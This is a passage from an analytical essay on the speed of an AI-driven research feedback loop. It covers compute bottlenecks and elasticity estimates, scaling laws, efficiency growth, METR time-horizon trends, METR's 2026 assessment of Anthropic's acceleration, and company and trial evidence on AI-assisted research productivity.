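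A constant $p$ implies an elasticity of 1 between labor and the computing used for experiments, so more labor always helps, but with diminishing returns. If the elasticity were 0.61 and the two inputs had equal weight, as in the two-task example, even unlimited labor would speed up research less than threefold. If hardware growth keeps adding half a year of progress each year, tripling the pace of software research gives two years of progress in one year, and multiplying it by 7.7 gives a little over four. These figures leave out any further acceleration or slowdown.

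Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion requires in each case. In the notation of Jones's equation, with $\gamma$ for the weight of computing in research, their conditions are:

| Elasticity between labor and computing | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda > \beta$, the same as r above 1 |
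| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ |
| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$, so ideas become easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. An elasticity below 1 limits progress more here than in Tadepalli's model, because AI can escape a bottleneck between tasks by learning the remaining ones, but it can't learn its way past a fixed supply of chips.

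The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company responds to a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages by raising computing per employee by more than 1%, computing and labor are substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, far above the threshold of 1.

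Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest frontier training run. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

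Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of how much computing companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The other estimate, 2.58, falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. And if raw computing were the right input, controlling for the size of frontier runs should not have changed the estimate.

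Much therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. GovAI concludes from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion, and that nobody knows whether they have to. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments need less compute, so the same chips could run more and more of them. But better algorithms also improve the frontier model, so if researchers have to test each idea near the frontier, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests as before.

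Companies could avoid this problem by learning from small experiments. If tests at one-thousandth of full size reliably predict what happens at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-time gain that leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For research to keep accelerating, the AI systems doing it would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. That may be possible, but the data from 2014 to 2024 can't show it, since people did nearly all the research in that period.

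Tadepalli took the central elasticity of 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, which gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. *GATE* combines a model of AI development driven by computing, a model of which work AI can automate, and a growth model in which companies decide how much to invest. Tadepalli says that such values draw on economy-wide estimates of how well machines replace workers, and that nobody has estimated the elasticity between human and AI labor in AI research. The figure is a reasonable placeholder, but its use in several models isn't additional evidence for it.

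### Training time and data

Extra researchers cannot directly shorten a training run that takes months, but they can develop better algorithms that do. A company can use the efficiency gain to train faster instead of training a better model. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can produce an equally good model in half the time.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note from Forethought, examined how much retraining would slow such an explosion. With an initial training run of 100 days, the explosion took about three times as long as it would have without retraining, and lasted more than ten months unless the parameters were very extreme. With an initial run of 30 days, it took about twice as long and lasted more than seven months. A separate theoretical analysis in the note gave smaller delays because it assumed that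 companies would have shortened their training runs before the explosion began.

These results count against a takeoff in days or weeks. They do less to limit the number of years of progress in the fastest twelve months, since a ten-month explosion fits inside that period, but they would limit progress in the fastest four months more. The note also assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and a minimum length like the one Ord describes would eventually stop the acceleration. Luuk (2026) argues similarly in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that, for experiments in general, greater intelligence helps in choosing what to test but does not shorten the test, although digital tests can be very fast.

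Limits on training data may also slow takeoff. Models now learn from human writing, expert demonstrations, and practice problems based on software that people built, none of which goes far beyond human ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because AI systems can already generate better-than-human data through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so abilities that are hard to score might lag.

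### Whether the brakes would hold

The history of algorithms provides part of the case for strong brakes. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save proportionally more computing in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have depended on growth in computing. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale would reduce Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.1, which would rule out a software explosion.

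Early acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that procedure's computing to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If the software that carries out calculations on a chip already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, it can improve only by a factor of two. A company could then measure a real acceleration that ends within months.

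The reply is that AI can start improving the remaining procedures before the spurt ends. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. It models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, a simple simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Real growth would hit physical limits first, and we can infer little from the six-year figure about the fastest twelve months. But the result weakens the argument that fixed hardware will stop the loop, because hardware in the model does not stay fixed for long.

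Forethought puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. It gives higher odds to two slower loops: 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for expanding chip production. These estimates are judgments based on qualitative arguments. They suggest that if a software explosion fails, acceleration could still come later, at a pace set by how fast companies can build factories.

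Current data suggest the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1: the return to research effort, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from better algorithms. They estimate the return to research at 1 and the effect of algorithms on the index at 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

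To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since the release of Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the researchers think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But 9% is an average, and the recent gain could be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 as a whole than about the newest models.

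### An equation without a conservation law

Theory narrows the problem by giving the loop a mathematical form and specifying what must be true for progress to keep accelerating. It also shows which measurements would be most useful. A better estimate of efficiency growth would be more informative than another estimate of the time horizon, and evidence that small experiments predict the results of large ones would weaken the main argument for a compute bottleneck.

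Climate models are constrained by conservation of energy. If the Earth absorbs more energy than it emits, the difference has to heat the planet, and estimates of clouds, water vapor and ice all have to fit into the same energy budget. Models of AI research have no comparable law for how researchers, chips and existing algorithms combine to produce a better algorithm. Modelers assume a constant elasticity largely because it is convenient, and the elasticity could change as AI takes over more of the work.

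This leaves structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a model has the right form, beyond any uncertainty about its parameters. Cunningham and colleagues give a striking example. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $T$ training computing and $C$ capability, and compare

$$C = A \times T \qquad \text{with} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

As long as $A$ stays below $T$, the two equations give exactly the same results. A researcher who had only such data could estimate every parameter perfectly and still not know which equation was right. But if $T$ stays fixed while AI keeps improving the algorithms, capability rises without limit in the left equation and stops at $T^2$ in the right one. The right equation is deliberately extreme, but a likelihood for takeoff speed has to give some weight to forms like it. Widening the parameter ranges in the left equation would not account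 for them. To tell the two equations apart, someone would have to keep improving algorithms for a long time without increasing training compute, and no leading AI company has had a reason to try.

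## Historical trends in computing, algorithms and capabilities

Climate scientists can estimate climate sensitivity from thermometer readings that go back to the nineteenth century. They divide the observed warming by the extra heating that caused it, after allowing for the heat that the oceans are still absorbing. AI has a similar record, because companies have put more chips and researchers into it every year and models have improved. Dividing the improvement by the growth in research effort gives an estimate of r. But the AI record is much shorter, and researchers disagree about how to measure both the improvement and the research effort.

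### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured relation between the size of a training run and the error of the model that comes out of it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{a}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{b}{D^{0.28}}$$

The error measures how badly a model predicts the next word. $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. $E$ is the error that would remain even in a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a company divides its computation optimally between model size and training text, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the avoidable error, meaning the error above $E$. Halving the avoidable error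 takes about 90 times as much computation.

Scaling laws relate a model's error to inputs such as computing power, not to time. The speed of a feedback loop in AI research depends on how much research a better model can do and how much that research improves the next model, and scaling laws cover neither. Similarly, the known heating effect of a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't show how far clouds and melting ice will amplify the warming. Scaling laws are also a poor guide to what a model can do at a given level of error. Eth and Davidson point out that GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

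### Growth in computing, staff and efficiency

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Part of that growth came from cheaper chips. Todd reports that the price of computing historically fell by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. If prices stay high, the same growth in computing will cost more.

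Research staff has grown more slowly. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, and headcount across AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure, and published estimates of its growth rate differ by an order of magnitude.

| What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
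|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only gains that don't depend on scale | about 8 years | 1.1-fold |
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Running language models at a fixed score on a science test | 7 months | 3.2-fold |
| Price of running language models of equal performance, since November 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

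The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. It covers only pretraining. Developers then improve a model through further training, better prompts and software that lets it use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as training with five times the computation. The eight-month figure therefore probably understates software progress. The price-based figure probably overstates it, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits.

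Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to separate software progress from hardware progress. They used the prices of models that anyone can download to infer how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing improvements in hardware, they found the required computation fell 3.2-fold a year. This is the most relevant estimate for takeoff, because the efficiency of running models determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. But the estimate is based on few models and a short period. Tadepalli's central value of 2.5-fold a year combines this estimate with three estimates of training efficiency.

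The slowest estimate in the table derives from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by another team led by Gundlach. It leaves out the compute savings that grow with the size of the training run. Researchers who compare old and new algorithms at today's scale include those savings, which is one reason the estimates differ so much. Without more chips, these savings would stop growing unless AI found algorithms that worked better at the existing scale.

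With Tadepalli's central estimate and 4.5-fold annual growth in computing, companies gain the equivalent of about eleven times as much computation each year as the year before. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that removes about 31% of the avoidable error, while better algorithms alone would remove 13%. In a takeoff driven by software, software progress would therefore have to speed up considerably just to match the current combined pace of software and chips.

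### Measuring what models can do

Lower prediction error doesn't show directly whether a model can do research, so forecasters rely more on tests of capability. METR's time horizon is the most widely used. Skilled people first complete a set of software and research tasks while METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has the form

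$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (This $k$ is unrelated to Tadepalli's tail index.) Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a $k$ of about 0.53. On that curve, the model would still complete 23% of tasks that take a person 140 hours. The horizon is the middle of a gradual decline, and a model with a 14-hour horizon is unreliable on much shorter tasks.

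In version 1.1 of METR's task set, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). These rates are equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. The longer series combines old and new estimates, because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for the new version. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because re-estimating them would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools.

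The estimated growth rate also depends on the period chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. A few months later, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It expected this because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning, which could no longer grow so much faster than their total computing once it made up a sizable share of it.

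No slowdown was visible by late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The reported horizon was near the top of that range.

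The steady rate is also evidence against a very recent acceleration in public models. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is only 1.2 times as fast as the trend since 2023 and falls within that trend's interval. However, a line fitted to several years of data is slow to reflect a change in the last few months.

### Why measurement is getting harder

The strongest models can now do nearly all the tasks used to test them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original trend depended mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was then estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to distinguish between strong models, and METR had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person. Timing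 people instead gets more expensive as models improve, because the tasks must be longer. If horizons grow sevenfold from a 40-hour week, a task at the new horizon takes an expert seven weeks.

Kinniment and colleagues addressed this problem in METR's update of 20 November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to score, so the time-horizon trend may overstate progress on the research work that AI would automate last. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, who take longer than automatic scoring and can disagree.

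The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial escape from outgrown tests. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Harder benchmarks can then replace easy ones while the scale stays the same. Epoch AI believes that the index began rising faster in early 2024. On Anthropic's own version, its Mythos model made about six months of progress in two. Todd considers four explanations:

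- chance, or Anthropic catching up after a period behind the trend
- an unusually large increase in training computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use
- general skills at long tasks, which would keep improving results
- AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive

Todd finds the first two the most plausible. Neither would give much reason to expect the faster pace to last.

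Large values of $v$, the number of years of past progress made in the fastest year, would also be hard to observe with these measures. At the rate since 2023, a year of progress is about 2.8 doublings of the time horizon. Three years of progress would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to about six and a half years of full-time work. Ten years would lengthen it to almost five million years of work, which nobody could test. For large $v$, we would need some other way to extend the old trend.

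### From growth rates to returns

Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor, both in natural logarithms per year:

$$r = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including those by Erdil and colleagues (2024) for chess programs and by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for computer vision and language models.

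| Source | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

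Most of the central values are above 1, but of the five estimates that give both a central value and a range, only one excludes a return below 1. The chess estimate has the narrowest range and the lowest central value. Chess programming is an older field than language modeling, so its return may be lower because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Chess could also be a poor guide to language models. Tadepalli names removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data as two easy gains that language-model developers have already used up.

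The division assumes that research input has grown steadily for a long time, but it hasn't. Suppose staff grew by 35% a year before ChatGPT and then at Tadepalli's rate for three years. Cumulative research would include the earlier work, so it would have grown at an average of only 0.55 a year over those three years. The same growth in efficiency would then imply an r of 1.7.

A more serious difficulty is that staff and computing grew together. Tadepalli's ratio credits all the gains in efficiency to researchers, but researchers also had far more chips for experiments. If research computing grew in step with training computing, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, and both grew 4.5-fold a year (1.50 in natural logarithms), then

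$$0.92 = 0.86\,u + 1.50\,w$$

where $u$ is the return to labor and $w$ is the return to computing. One equation cannot determine two unknowns. If computing contributed nothing, $u$ is 1.07. If $w$ is 0.1, $u$ falls to 0.90, and if $w$ is 0.3, to 0.55. On fixed hardware only labor can grow, so $u$ would have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and any $w$ above about 0.04 puts it below that. Climate scientists have a similar problem with industrial haze, which increased along with carbon dioxide and offset an uncertain part of its heating.

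An error in the numerator could have the opposite effect. Eth and Davidson think new capabilities may have contributed more to software progress than achieving old ones with less compute. If total software progress was twice as fast as efficiency growth alone, $u$ would be 1.6 even with $w$ at 0.3. So the historical record is compatible with returns well below and well above 1, and the choice of what to count affects the answer more than the statistical error within any one estimate.

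Most of the record also comes from research led by people. At 2.4-fold a year, staff grew about 14-fold in three years, while Davidson and Houlden's scenario multiplies research labor by 900 almost at once. Nobody has observed returns over so large a jump. AI's growing contribution distorts the most recent data. If AI made each researcher 1.5 times as productive over a year in which staff grew at the usual rate, research input would have grown by 1.27 natural-log units instead of 0.86, and the estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.73.

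The disagreement among these estimates affects takeoff speed less than the uncertainty about the initial speedup does. With $p$ at 0.3, ten doublings of efficiency take 12.2 times as long as the first doubling using the chess value of 0.83, and 6.7 times as long using the language-model value of 1.89, a difference of less than a factor of two.

### Is the loop too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the historical data count against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

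The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers today. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6-fold. Over the same 16 points of Epoch's index, that is only 3% per point instead of the required 15%, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger, which is at the lower end of Naam's range.

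Naam's second argument concerns the time horizon itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes.

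Some of this gap could come from the method. Critics suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks were impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On Opus 4.6's curve, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 14. Other critics suggested that Epoch's index is a poor basis for the conversion, or that Anthropic, which has released less detailed data, is far ahead of the other two companies.

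A constant gap would matter little for r, which depends on growth rates. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, and a fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain that. In Tadepalli's model, with the other inputs at their central values, capability returns fall below 1 if horizons take more than about 15 months to double. If horizons on real research work grew that slowly, the remaining human tasks could prevent an explosion even with rapid gains in efficiency. Four months of data from one company can't establish such a slow trend, but they are a reason to give the benchmark trend less weight.

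Those who see a faster trend rely mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz puts the speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it set for dramatic acceleration, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly toward earlier automation of research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. Davidson separates the feedback loop that could drive such an explosion into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. AI has strengthened the first step much more than Davidson expected. The pace of progress has doubled without a serious shortage of computing, which rules out the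 strictest bottlenecks at the second step, though shortages could still appear later. At the third step, research effort has produced more than the older data suggested, because reinforcement learning made progress easier and so caused some of the recent speedup.

The historical record is most ambiguous about the third step. If reinforcement learning permanently raised the return to research, estimates based on older data are too low, but if it was a single large discovery whose gains companies are now using up, a value of r fitted to the past two years will be too high. A slowdown in 2027 despite growing help from AI, like the one *METR Time Horizons* predicted, would support the second explanation.

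## Measurements and experiments on AI-assisted research

The historical estimates of r mostly describe research done by people. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at leading companies for outsiders to measure the feedback loop while it was running. METR made the most thorough attempt in its assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

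The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a model in its own research for months before the public sees it, so public releases lag behind actual progress. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including those models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump with the Mythos model.

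METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

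The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

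The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers go faster, and this includes most of what METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the measurements most needed to model takeoff. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Someone relying on the public figures alone should use a likelihood that is only a little lower at 1.3 than at 2.

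The baseline period also defines $v$, the number of years of past progress made in the fastest year after full automation. The year to October 2026 therefore contained about 1.9 years of past progress on Anthropic's index, while people still did much of the research. $v$ could still be lower than 1.9, because the pace could fall again before AI takes over the rest of the research.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

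METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the staff it interviewed disagreed about the other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

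Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the 80%. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company whose staff becomes more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing. Ruling out faster growth in the computing used for training does not rule out faster growth in the computing used for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

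$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the company multiplies research computing by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing, leaving 20% for everything else.

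The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, but a company may have to take chips away from paying customers or buy them in a tight market. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli also infers the extra research computing from Anthropic's incentives, without data on what the company did. The objection is plausible, but no one can put much weight on the 44% without that data.

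The distinction matters for takeoff because a company can move chips from customers to research only until research has all of them. If that shift produced much of the speedup, the same increase in AI labor would speed up research less when the number of research chips is fixed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This suggests that a company could keep accelerating if it can keep adding research chips, but it doesn't show how much the company could accelerate without adding more.

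### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. The best known is the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projected date depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual model for the spread of a technology, reaches 50% by October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks to be automated are much harder than the first.

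The share also depends on which work is counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and an engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write is still supervising it closely.

Some of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research:

- Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.
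- Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
- Researchers picked 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

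The first two tests have a clear score, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that kind of work to see the quickest gains and the earliest limits. The third test concerns judgment, which is harder to automate, but its evidence is weaker. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Every case also began with a human mistake, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude's judgment is generally better than a researcher's.

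OpenAI described similar progress in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

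Its November figures show uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. A 46% success rate implies a 50% time horizon of less than about three hours on these tasks, while The Information reported a horizon of about a work week for OpenAI's best model. The tasks differ, but the gap fits Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in companies' own work. Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on them.

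Anthropic's estimates of its overall acceleration have also risen. In April 2026 it put the effect of AI "well short of" a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August document. Its central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

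### Trials of developer productivity

None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment. Anthropic hired people, bought chips and adopted AI at the same time, and there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with. A randomized trial can isolate the effect of AI on individual tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. AI slowed the developers down by about 20%, though they thought it had sped them up by about 20%.

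That result describes models from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. It is still useful as a warning about self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI helped. METR collected new data on developers for a 2026 follow-up, which it described in its February progress report. But developers had become so attached to AI that a randomized trial was no longer possible, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers said they thought AI made them about twice as productive.

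The failure of the trial design is some evidence that AI now helps, though people can also prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. If developers refuse to work without AI on the tasks where it helps them most, a trial can include only the remaining tasks and will underestimate the benefit.

Surveys avoid this recruitment problem, but their answers are hard to interpret. METR (2026) criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a larger poll of 130 researchers in March. In informal emoji polls in October, employees put the average gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

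### What eight times as much code implies

Records of what people produce avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked in July 2026 what this implies about uplift, which is how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. Here an uplift of 4 means AI is as useful as working four times as fast on everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same standard, and in it Greenblatt doubted that AI had reached an uplift of 4 by April.

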